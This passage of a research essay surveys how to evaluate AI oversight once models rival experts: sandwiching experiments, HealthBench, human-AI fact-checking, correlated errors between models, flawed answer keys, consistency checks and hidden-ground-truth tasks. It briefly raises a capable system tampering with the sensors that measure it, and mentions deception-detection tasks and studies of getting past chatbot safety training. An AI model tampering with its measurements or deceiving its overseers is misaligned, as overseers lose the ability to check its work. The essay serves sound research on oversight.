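One possible fix is to give the experts access to the model too. If experts who can read and correct the model's answers do better than the model alone, their score is a ceiling again, and a more relevant one, since the non-experts also use the model.

OpenAI tried something close to this with HealthBench (2025), a benchmark of 5,000 realistic medical conversations built with 262 doctors from 60 countries. It has about 48,000 marking criteria for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clear communication, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks each answer against the criteria that apply to it. Doctors wrote some answers unaided, and for others they received answers from OpenAI's models that they could use as a starting point.

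The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors improved on answers from the September 2024 models. Doctors who worked unaided scored lowest. The April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored the doctors, and doctors who started from these newer models' answers could not improve them.

This result calls for some caution. Doctors don't normally write long chat replies to medical questions, and The Decoder notes that this format may suit AI better. GPT-4.1 was also both one of the models tested and the grader. OpenAI checked its grading and found that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another, which makes a large bias towards its own answers unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Finally, "could not improve" means that the doctors' edits did not raise the score on these criteria. A doctor might have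 removed a dangerous detail that no criterion covered.

The doctors' knowledge was still part of the measurement, because they had helped decide what a good answer should contain. The o3 model scored 0.60 out of 1, so it fell well short of meeting all the criteria, even though it beat the doctors' own answers. People can often recognise a requirement that they would forget to satisfy in their own reply. For sandwiching, such criteria leave room to measure improvement at the top of the scale, but a perfect score is not an expert ceiling, since no expert has shown that anyone can reach it.

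### What it takes to have surpassed the experts

Reports that a model has "surpassed human experts" can describe three quite different results:

| Whom the model has beaten | What can still serve as a ceiling |
|---|---|
| The average expert | The best individual expert, or a group of experts |
| Every single expert | A group, if its members make different mistakes |
| A panel with ample time and tools | No human score |

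The GPQA comparison establishes only the weakest of these results, that the model beats the average expert. The right expert can do far better than the average. For example, in the specialty where one *ChemExplain* chemist scored 94.1%, a model that scored 85% would beat the group's average of 73.3% and still leave nine points for assisted non-experts to gain. Researchers who use the best expert as their ceiling should choose that person on one set of questions and measure the score on another, because the top scorer on a single test has usually had some luck.

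A model that is more accurate than every individual expert may still be less accurate than the same experts as a group. Suppose five experts each get 80% of a set of two-option questions right, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote would be right 94% of the time, so a model with 90% accuracy would be more accurate than any of the five but less accurate than their vote. Real experts make some of the same mistakes because they share training and textbooks, so the benefit of voting is smaller in practice. A team can't calculate this ceiling from the individual scores, so it has to collect several experts' answers to the same questions and count the votes.

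Time and tools can raise the human score further. *HealthBench Professional* is a set of harder conversations between clinicians and AI. Its human baseline, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), comes from specialists who had unlimited time, the internet and medical databases, but no AI. This is a much stronger baseline than a doctor answering from memory. A model that beat those specialists would still not have beaten a panel that discussed each case and pooled its members' knowledge.

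If a model is more accurate than such an expert panel, no human score can serve as a ceiling. Showing that the model is more accurate requires correct answers from a source other than the panel, such as a laboratory measurement or the later course of an illness.

### What people add to a better model

Experts or ordinary raters who are less accurate than a model overall may still be right about some of the questions it gets wrong, but combining their judgments with the model's may not improve accuracy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 studies cited by Jain and colleagues, found that human-AI teams often did worse than the better partner alone. Teams were more likely to outperform both partners when people were more accurate than the AI, or when the AI did only part of the task. When the AI was more accurate, people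 found it harder to improve on its results.

The fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind show how people can help under that condition. The AI rater was more accurate than the ordinary raters but, as far as anyone knew, not more accurate than experts. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project while it was under way, Bridgers (2024) called the arrangement a kind of sandwich, with the AI above the raters and below expert fact-checkers.

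Jain and colleagues took their answer key from those better fact-checkers. Three people from a pool trained for the work judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority judgment became the label. The researchers dropped any sentence that any of the three thought needed no checking. They reviewed some of the labels themselves and found them very accurate. Since these labels define what is correct, the study could not have detected an AI that was better than the trained fact-checkers.

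To find the cases where people might help, the researchers used the AI's confidence:

1. They ran the AI on each sentence 50 times and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33 on average.
2. They took the majority verdict as the AI's answer, and the share of outputs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.
3. They accepted the AI's answer when its confidence was above 62%.
4. They used the majority vote of human raters for the rest.

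This approach sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences to human raters. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, a difference of about 30 sentences. That raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. When raters also saw the AI's search results and quotations, their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time, about 67 sentences more than the AI, raising accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%.

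Part of this last gain may come from experience, because the researchers opened that round to everyone who had taken part before. They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, which probably inflates the results slightly. By a later round, raters working without AI assistance had individually improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining their votes with the AI's confident answers gave 90.3%.

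The form of assistance determined whether raters kept their own judgement. The researchers compared nine forms with an unassisted group, using separate participants for each. On the 280 sentences, the main results were:

| What raters saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
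| The AI's verdict only | More accurate | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict, with or without confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

A verdict with either an explanation or a confidence figure therefore caused over-reliance, even though the raters had read several warnings that the AI might mislead them. The researchers repeated the test of a verdict with an explanation, this time offering to double raters' hourly pay for at least 80% accuracy, but the raters still did significantly worse than unassisted people where the AI was wrong. The pair of opposing outputs, a simple form of debate, avoided over-reliance but also failed to help where the AI was right. It was twice as long as any other form of assistance, and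 some raters may have ignored it.

Xu and colleagues looked for the same benefit across a much wider range of tasks and found little of it. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, on academic knowledge, facts, long documents and detecting deception, and collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini. On the 952 questions in the main test, the best way of choosing between the human and AI answers scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone, a gain of about four questions. The researchers acknowledge that their study was far too small to establish an effect of that size.

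People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions. Choosing perfectly between the two answers would have added these to the AI's score, for a total of 77.8%, but it was hard to tell which questions they were. GPT-5-mini was about as confident when wrong as when right, whereas the DeepMind fact-checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. On the deception tasks, using confidence to identify the AI's mistakes worked no better than chance. These were also among the tasks where people could help most. In one set, where they looked for a hidden agenda, people scored 83.3% and the AI 81.7%.

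Xu and colleagues also tried having the AI split each question into smaller ones and pass the uncertain parts to people. On selected questions where the AI had low confidence, this raised accuracy by 25 points for questions about long stories but lowered it by 41.7 points for GPQA Diamond questions. This method got none of the deception questions right. When the conversation under review was about gardening, for instance, the AI produced smaller questions about gardening and did not ask anyone whether the other system was behaving suspiciously.

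Neither study had experts working with a model that was better than they were. Xu and colleagues expect that results might differ with experts on questions that need specialised knowledge. HealthBench is closer to that situation, and its doctors did not measurably improve the newer models' answers. But they edited whole replies without being told where the model was likely to be wrong. The fact-checking result suggests that a better test would show experts only the cases where the model is unsure.

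### Moving to harder questions

When a model becomes more accurate than the experts, the obvious response is to find questions on which the experts are still ahead. OpenAI made a similar point about model benchmarks when GPT-5.2 reached 92% on GPQA, writing that harder benchmarks would be needed to track progress.

There is a good case for running sandwiching experiments where experts still outperform the model. An expert ceiling directly measures what competent supervision can achieve, and an experiment needs only one subject in which the experts are better than the model and the model is better than the participants. The subject can be narrow, or even a selection of cases within a subject, like the 280 sentences at Google DeepMind on which humans did better than the AI, although the AI was far better on the whole set. Models' abilities are uneven enough that experts probably still do better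 on some topics or cases in many fields where models lead on average.

Harder tests exist. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, using tools, scored 57.2% on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert-written academic questions, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. But a model's low score doesn't show that experts would do better. *Humanity's Last Exam* covers dozens of subjects, and no one person could be expected to answer most of it. To turn it into a sandwiching task, a team would have to recruit specialists in each subject and test them on questions they had not written.

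A sandwiching study also has to finish before the model overtakes the experts. On Terminal-Bench Science, another of the tests in the same announcement, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4% and Astra scored 64.6%. Studies with people move more slowly. The published version of Recchia and colleagues' second study appeared nearly three years after the model it tested. A team can keep its expert ceiling by continuing to test an old model, but it will learn only how people cope with that model's mistakes, which may be easier to catch than a newer model's.

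As models improve, the subjects where experts still outperform them will become more unusual. Researchers would choose these subjects because models do badly there, sometimes simply because they lack the knowledge. If non-experts then fail to get good answers from the model, the oversight method may not be at fault. If they succeed, the method may still fail in the subjects where models are strongest, which is where people will most need it.

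Narrow subjects also have few specialists, and those few may differ as widely as the two oncologists who checked *OpenMTB-Audit*. If only a handful of people in the world are qualified, the ceiling could depend mostly on which of them were available.

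## Scoring with a flawed answer key or none

When no available expert is reliably better than the model, researchers can still score answers against an answer key. Large keys usually contain some mistakes, which matter more as scores approach 100%, because the key may then be wrong more often than the answers being scored. Other methods rely instead on how often people agree, on options that specialists can rule out, or on contradictions between a model's answers. All of them can mislead when different people or models make the same mistakes.

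### What a score against a flawed key means

Suppose a judge answers multiple-choice questions with *k* options each. The judge may be a person, a model, or a person working with a model. Let *a* be the judge's true accuracy and *q* the share of questions on which the key is right. The judge's answer can match the key in two ways:

- Both are right. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the key's, this happens on a share *aq* of the questions.
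- Both are wrong in the same way. Both are wrong on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*) of the questions, and if every wrong option is equally likely, the judge picks the key's wrong option one time in *k* − 1.

Adding the two gives the score:

agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) ÷ (k − 1)

With four options and a key that is right on 94% of the questions, three judges would score as follows:

| Judge | True accuracy | Score against the key |
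|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 94.0% |
| Makes mistakes independently of the key | 94% | 88.5% |
| Makes exactly the key's mistakes | 94% | 100% |

The judge who repeats the key's mistakes scores six points higher than the perfect judge, despite being six points less accurate. The formula does not apply to this judge because the judge's mistakes are not independent of the key's.

Partial overlap can have the same effect. On 1,000 questions, the perfect judge matches the key 940 times. Another judge repeats 30 of the key's 60 mistakes and makes 20 elsewhere. It gains 30 matches and loses 20, so it scores 95%, one point above the perfect judge. Near the ceiling, a higher score may therefore reflect more shared error rather than more accuracy.

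If a judge scores above *q*, the share of questions the key gets right, it must share some of the key's errors. If the key is right on 94% of the questions and a judge scores 97%, the judge must have given the same wrong answer as the key on at least 3% of them. The same reasoning applied to GPT-6 Astra's score on GPQA. The check works only if someone has estimated *q*, for instance by carefully rechecking a sample of the key.

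Keys written by specialists can still contain many faults. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics. An error in a problem does not always make the recorded answer wrong, so *q* was not necessarily 58%. Still, the errors made small differences between high scores on the old version hard to interpret.

Other answer keys come mostly from models. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tested an automated judge of code quality on 54 directories of source code. Senior engineers had scored only 15. The reference scores for the other 39 came from a model that Wahi had tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, on a five-point scale. Wahi concedes that this gives a language model the role the paper argues against, but says the alternative was to have no benchmark. A judge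 built on a related model could match those 39 scores partly because it makes the same mistakes.

Optimising a system against a wrong answer key can also make the system worse. In Wahi's work on compliance review, an automated optimiser deleted correct rules to make the system's output match one corrupted label.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Independent errors are a convenient assumption, and researchers can test it wherever they have a good key. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use an expression of the same form as the one above to calculate how often two independent models would agree. They then measure how far real models exceed that figure:

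similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two models have a similarity of 0 if they agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 if they always agree. If we treated the key above as one of the two models, the judge with independent mistakes would have a similarity of 0 to it, and the judge who repeats its mistakes would have a similarity of 1.

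Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared only models from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the trend is not mainly due to questions that are hard for every model.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

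Those models are now old, but newer ones still share mistakes. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. Both models were wrong on 282 of the 4,264 items compared, when about 45 would be expected if their errors were independent.

When an evaluation uses a model's answers as the key, that model's errors distort the scores. Kim and colleagues scored other models against the answers of one strong model, then compared the results with scores from the true key. The strong model's key overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because they got no credit for being right where the key was wrong. Using an expert's opinion as the key likewise limits the measured accuracy of models that outperform the expert.

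Choosing a judge from another company does not remove the bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Better models deserve higher marks, which explains part of the correlation, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on the multiple-choice version.

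A vote among models is also an unreliable answer key. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, so a key based on the vote would have been less accurate than one of the models it was used to score. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

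This seems to be less of a problem for panels of people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Adding a person to a panel therefore usually adds more new information than adding a model.

Shared mistakes also limit what a weaker supervisor can teach a stronger model. Goel and colleagues repeated Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment with smaller open models and found that the student gained more on tasks where its mistakes differed from its supervisor's. They also found that the "strong ceiling", the student's accuracy after training on true labels, averaged 86.3%, but a student that also learned everything its supervisor got right would have reached 89.2%. This gap shrinks as the two models' mistakes overlap more.

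### What agreement between annotators implies

Disagreement between experts limits how accurate they can be, even if nobody knows the right answers. If two experts give different answers to 20% of the questions, at least one is wrong on each of those questions, so their error rates add up to at least 20%. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to work out what disagreement implies about experts' competence. Two experts who agree on everything may still both be wrong, and the paper stresses that logic cannot establish whether the key is correct.

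*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses agreement to test, without true labels, whether a model is more accurate than the average person who labelled the data. It calculates the highest accuracy the average labeller could have and the lowest accuracy the model could have. If the model's minimum is above the labeller's maximum, the model is more accurate.

The upper limit on the annotators' accuracy depends on one annotator being at least as likely to be right when another is right as when the other is wrong. Two annotators with the same accuracy *a* are then both right on at least *a*² of the questions. They agree whenever both are right, so their agreement rate is at least *a*², and *a* is at most the square root of that rate. If they agree on 81% of the questions, neither can be more than 90% accurate.

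Real annotators differ in accuracy, so the proven version is slightly looser. It averages agreement over all pairs, and counts each annotator as also forming a pair with themselves, with 100% agreement:

maximum average accuracy = √(average agreement over all pairs)

The model's minimum accuracy is how often it matches the annotators' combined label, such as their majority vote. This assumes instead that, where the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. The questions where the model is right and the label is wrong then make up for any matches on wrong answers, so the model's true accuracy is at least as high as this match rate.

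Their clearest case is SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The calculation for its 10,000 test pairs goes as follows:

1. Five annotators labelled each pair, and any two of them agreed about 77% of the time.
2. Counting each annotator's agreement with themselves raises the average to about 82%.
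3. The square root gives a maximum average accuracy of 90.4%.
4. SemBERT, a language model published in 2020, matched the combined label on 91.9% of the pairs.

If the assumptions hold, SemBERT was at least 1.5 points more accurate than the average annotator. Xu, Walder and Xu report 0.9999 confidence in this conclusion, but they calculated it with an approximate maximum of 87.9%, which leaves out the annotators' agreement with themselves. With the proven maximum of 90.4%, the same formula gives only about 0.7.

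Correlated errors affect the two limits differently. Annotators who make the same mistakes agree more often, which raises the calculated maximum for their accuracy. This error is conservative because it makes the maximum harder for a model to beat. But if the model repeats the annotators' mistakes, the calculated minimum for its accuracy can be higher than its true accuracy.

If the combined SNLI label were wrong on 5% of the pairs and SemBERT repeated the mistake on four fifths of them, four points of its 91.9% score would be shared mistakes, and its true accuracy could be at most 88.9%. The test would no longer show that SemBERT beat the average annotator. A model trained on labels from similar annotators could easily learn such mistakes.

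The researchers checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which people and models identified the most common colour or shape in an image. The assumptions held in both. But people and models have little reason to share a misconception when counting coloured shapes, so this is weak support for using the method on harder subjects. The researchers recommend collecting a small set of true labels wherever possible. The method also provides no information about experts unless the annotators are experts.

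### Specialists who can only rule out an answer

A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the illness is not heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to estimate a model's accuracy from many such judgments that rule out an answer, without needing a specialist who knows all the answers.

Each of the *k* options belongs to one field, and each field has a specialist. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have an ordinary label. If the specialist says no, they can exclude one option, and because the specialist was chosen at random, that option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones.

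The researchers then count how often the model chose the excluded option, which is its match rate. A model with accuracy *a* gives a wrong answer on a share 1 − *a* of the questions, and its wrong answer is the excluded one *1* time in *k* − 1. The match rate is therefore (1 − *a*) ÷ (*k* − 1), which rearranges to:

accuracy = 1 − (k − 1) × match rate

With four options and a match rate of 5%, the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%.

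Each exclusion carries less information than a full label, so the method needs 1 + (*k* − 2) ÷ *a* times as many exclusions as full labels for the same precision. That is about 3.4 times as many for the model above, and 71 times as many for a model that is 20% accurate on questions with 16 options. Noise can also make the estimated accuracy negative, an impossible result. With 16 options, this happens whenever the match rate is above 6.7%.

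Yin and colleagues tested the method on Japanese financial reports, where the model had to name the company's industry, and on medical abstracts, where it had to name the type of disease. No specialists took part. The researchers generated the exclusions from the known answers, so every exclusion was correct.

| Test | Full labels only | Exclusions only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 496 financial reports | 19.4% ± 7.1 | 10.8% ± 16.5 | 18.0% ± 6.5 |
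| 3,269 financial reports | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 22.6% ± 2.6 |
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% ± 1.0 | 68.8% ± 1.1 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |

The figures are estimates of the model's accuracy, averaged over three runs, with the typical standard deviation of a single run. The combined estimate gives more weight to whichever source is more precise. The financial reports covered 16 industries and had 15 exclusions for every full label, yet adding the exclusions reduced the uncertainty only slightly. The exclusions helped more with the medical abstracts.

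These tests confirm the statistics but do not show how well real specialists would do. A specialist who excludes the true answer penalises every model that gets the question right. Suppose each question has four options and specialists exclude the true answer in 20 of 1,000 exclusions. If a model answers all 20 of those questions correctly, its match rate rises by two percentage points and its estimated accuracy falls by six points. A model that makes the same mistakes as the specialists avoids the penalty.

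The choice of option can also introduce correlation. If specialists volunteered exclusions instead of answering a random question, they would tend to exclude the least plausible options. The model would rarely choose those either, so its match rate would be close to zero and its estimated accuracy close to 100%, even if it made many subtler mistakes. Choosing the specialist at random prevents this, and is the most important part of the procedure to keep.

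Yin and colleagues note that the method needs questions with a fixed set of options, or ones that people can convert into that form. Their example is a fault in a large software service, where the engineers responsible for each component could say whether the fault came from theirs. The method would be useful in sandwiching experiments only while specialists know the limits of their own fields better than the model does. For example, it would not help once the model was more reliable than a cardiologist about what counts as heart disease.

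### Contradictions between answers

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests models without an answer key by checking whether their answers to related questions follow rules that the true answers must follow. For example, a team's chance of winning the next World Cup cannot exceed its chance of surviving the group stage. If a model's answers break such a rule, at least one of them must be wrong, although the test does not show which.

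They tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns should not change who is winning. On 200,000 such positions, the engine's evaluation, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, the engine recommended a move for Black that reduced its own estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to zero, a mistake that even a chess novice could recognise.

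Such contradictions become harder to find as models improve. When the researchers let the engine search eight times as many positions before each evaluation, large contradictions became 3 to 6.6 times rarer. A program that looked for troublesome positions found up to nine times as many contradictions as random sampling did.

The now-obsolete language models they tested contradicted themselves much more often. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% on 10.9% of question pairs. Telling it to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9% but made its answers to paraphrased questions slightly less consistent. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5 refused a defendant bail but granted it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse.

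The same team and others developed the idea further in forecasting, where the true answers aren't known until later. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) score a contradiction by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against it. For example, if a model gives two rival candidates a 60% chance each, a gambler can bet against both and profit whatever happens.

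More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, but the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error varied by rule and question source. It reached 0.92 for one rule about conditional probabilities. For the rule about an event and its opposite, it was 0.60 on questions from prediction markets and −0.36 on questions made from news articles.

A model's forecasts can also be consistent but uninformative. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes three of their ten checks. They also built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules the system used, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules. Consistency is therefore a poor training target, but checking for it is still useful for exposing mistakes.

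Zhang and colleagues measured how many mistakes one simple version of the method misses. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same finance questions in several forms, for example with the options reordered, the wording changed or the text translated. A consistent model should keep its answer, or change it accordingly when the researchers reverse the question.

| | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
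| Consistent and right | 84.5% |
| Inconsistent but right | 6.8% |
| Inconsistent and wrong | 3.5% |
| Consistent but wrong | 5.2% |

Consistent answers were more often right, but 60% of the wrong answers were consistent. Trusting only the consistent answers would have reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. In more than three quarters of the consistent mistakes, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question, so asking again would not have exposed them. The results come only from finance, and the proportions may differ in other subjects.

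This is correlated error within a single model, which answers every version of a question from the same mistaken belief and so gets them all wrong. Rules that connect different questions are harder to satisfy by accident, but a model with a false but coherent picture of a subject could satisfy them too. Comparing several models' answers helps only where their mistakes differ, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of the items they shared.

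Fluri and colleagues also point out that failing to find faults in an incomplete search does not show that there are none. A failed check is still valuable to non-experts because they can see the contradiction without knowing the subject, as some participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study did.

### Experts and non-experts with the same help

Cotra proposed another comparison that needs no answer key. Researchers give experts and non-experts the same assistance and check whether the two groups reach the same answers. If they do, expertise doesn't affect the answers once people have that assistance.

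That result would be encouraging if the assistance had taught the non-experts what the experts know. But the groups would also agree perfectly if both accepted everything the model said, because the comparison measures only whether the groups' answers match, not whether they are correct.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. The assisted experts correct 40 of its mistakes, the assisted non-experts correct ten of those 40, and neither group changes a correct answer. The experts are then 94% accurate and the non-experts 91%, and the two groups agree on 97% of the questions. Comparing their answers cannot expose the 60 mistakes that both groups accepted.

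Convergence can also improve because the experts get worse. If they came to trust the model more and corrected only 15 mistakes, including the ten that the non-experts caught, agreement would rise to 99.5% while the experts' accuracy fell to 91.5%. Researchers could detect this by recording how often the experts change the model's answer, and by asking the experts for their own answer before showing them the model's.

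Researchers learn more from disagreement. In the example, the groups differ on 30 questions, and on each one the experts noticed something that the assistance did not help the non-experts see. A team could study those questions to improve the oversight method. In real data, some disagreements would also come from experts wrongly overruling the model, so the team would need another way to find out who was right.

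Giving each group a different model would make it less likely that both accept the same mistake, but their mistakes still wouldn't be independent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from different companies, yet in Zhang and colleagues' data they were wrong together roughly six times as often as independent models would have been.

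## Tasks whose answers are known but hidden

When assisted experts and assisted non-experts disagree, researchers can tell who was right if the answer is already known from a source other than human judgment. The organiser of a contest to guess a cake's weight can name the winner without being good at guessing, because a scale gives the answer. Similarly, the correct answer in an evaluation with hidden ground truth must not depend on a human judge who is more accurate than the model, and nobody in the experiment, including the model, may see it before scoring.

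Bowkis and colleagues say that most of the experiments they propose need a proxy task, a task with known answers that stands in for work humans judge badly. They name two options:

- Tasks that a domain expert can supervise easily and a non-expert can't. The expert's evaluation supplies the answer.
- Completed research that is newer than the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The results exist, but the model has not read them.

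Expert judgments stop being a fair answer key once the model is more accurate than the experts. Only completed research can still serve as one, because the result of an experiment doesn't depend on how well anyone would have predicted it.

Bowkis and colleagues give a historical example of a whole field being wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. A panel of leading physicists in 1880 would probably have marked a model wrong for denying that the aether existed. But if the model had predicted the result of Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment, the experiment would have shown whether the prediction was right, whatever the panel believed.

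Completed research has two limits as a source of answers. An experiment shows what happened, but people still have to judge what the result means and whether the experiment was a good test. The supply of usable results also shrinks with every new model, because a later training cutoff leaves fewer results outside the model's training data. For some experiments, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, which leaves more results to choose from but tests oversight on a less capable system.

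They also suggest giving an agent the meeting notes, code and intermediate documents from a finished project, then comparing its continuation of the work with the human team's. Researchers could also ask non-experts to solve completed research problems with the help of agents, and vary how the teams are organised and how they review the work.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Cotra's proposal included an example in which a model picks stocks better than any hedge fund analyst. Researchers would train one version of the model on feedback from analysts who had AI assistance, and another with hindsight about which stocks had gone up over a year. If the two performed equally well, the analysts' feedback would have brought out as much of the model's ability as hindsight did. The version trained with hindsight serves as the strong ceiling, so no analyst has to be better than the model.

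Cotra recommended this as a research tool but was wary of relying on outcomes to train powerful systems, because a sufficiently capable system might interfere with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure them.

Outcomes are also noisy. An analyst who is right 55% of the time has real skill, but researchers would need about 385 independent predictions to measure that accuracy to within five percentage points. Because stocks tend to rise and fall together, researchers would need even more predictions than that. They would also have to wait a year for the answers, and the model might be obsolete by then.

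The outcome determines the answer to a forecasting question about an election, price or court decision, provided the question has clear rules for what counts. But a single outcome does not show whether the probability given was right. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been as good as the evidence allowed, so researchers can judge forecasters only over many questions.

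A team that doesn't want to wait can ask an older model about events after its training cutoff. The answers can leak through web searches that return newer pages, or through the questions themselves if someone wrote them after the event. For example, a model asked whether a little-known minister will resign by June could guess that something happened to make the minister newsworthy.

Outcomes also show only the results of what people tried. If a patient recovers on one treatment, nobody learns what would have happened on another, so the outcome alone cannot show whether the advice was the best available.

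### Predicting experiments that have already finished

Researchers avoid the wait by asking for predictions of recent experimental results that are already known. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced one such test, BrainBench. Each item pairs an abstract from a recent issue of the *Journal of Neuroscience* with an altered version that is still coherent but reports a substantially different result. The alteration might swap the roles of two brain regions or turn a decrease into an increase. The test-taker has to choose the original.

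Neuroscientists wrote some of the altered versions, and GPT-4 wrote others. According to a follow-up study, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, language models beat the experts by a large margin on both kinds. GPT-4 altered 100 cases, and 171 neuroscience experts each judged three of them, which gave about five judgements per case. The follow-up looks at combining people's judgements with models'. It used only the GPT-4 cases because the models' lead was smaller on them, and people may have nothing to add if the lead is too large.

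BrainBench treats the published abstract as the correct answer, so it measures agreement with published findings, some of which turn out to be wrong. The alterations may also leave traces in the wording, which would let a test-taker recognise the original without predicting the result. A model trained on the abstract could remember it. The cases in the follow-up date from 2023, so they are of little use for testing a current model.

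Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a similar test from AI conference papers. Each question describes two ideas, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safety training, and the task is to predict which performed better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answer is the idea that did better on most of them. The researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

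They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that searched for related papers. They also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, to answer 45 of the test questions.

| Who made the prediction | Accuracy on 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |
| The best expert on each topic, chosen after scoring | 60.0% |
| The fine-tuned system | 64.4% |

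The experts' majority vote on which of two ideas would win was no more accurate than a coin toss, so it would have been meaningless as an expert ceiling. The researchers could still score both the experts and the system against the recorded results. With only 45 pairs, the system's lead over the vote was seven pairs, and its own score has a margin of error of about 14 points. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the system scored 77%, while GPT-4.1 without the fine-tuning performed at about chance. The researchers counted a model's prediction as correct only if it chose the same winner when they presented the two ideas in the opposite order, a stricter rule than the experts faced.

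They took several precautions against leaks:

- At least one idea in each test pair was newer than 1 June 2024, GPT-4.1's cutoff.
- The search tool returned only papers from before that date.
- The descriptions of the ideas left out dates and results.
- Descriptions of older methods came from the papers that introduced them, because a paper proposing a rival method might describe them unfairly.

A system might score well by always choosing the newer idea, because each pair comes from a single paper and papers usually report that their new method won. This system's accuracy was about the same whether the newer idea had won or lost, which suggests that it did not rely on this shortcut. The researchers also tested it on 35 ideas from a separate study whose results had never appeared online. It scored 63.6%, lower than on the full test set but above chance.

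The answer key also contained errors, because a language model had extracted the results from the papers and sometimes misread whether higher or lower scores were better on a benchmark. The researchers paid students to check the test questions and gave them a bonus for catching one another's mistakes. Over four rounds, the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

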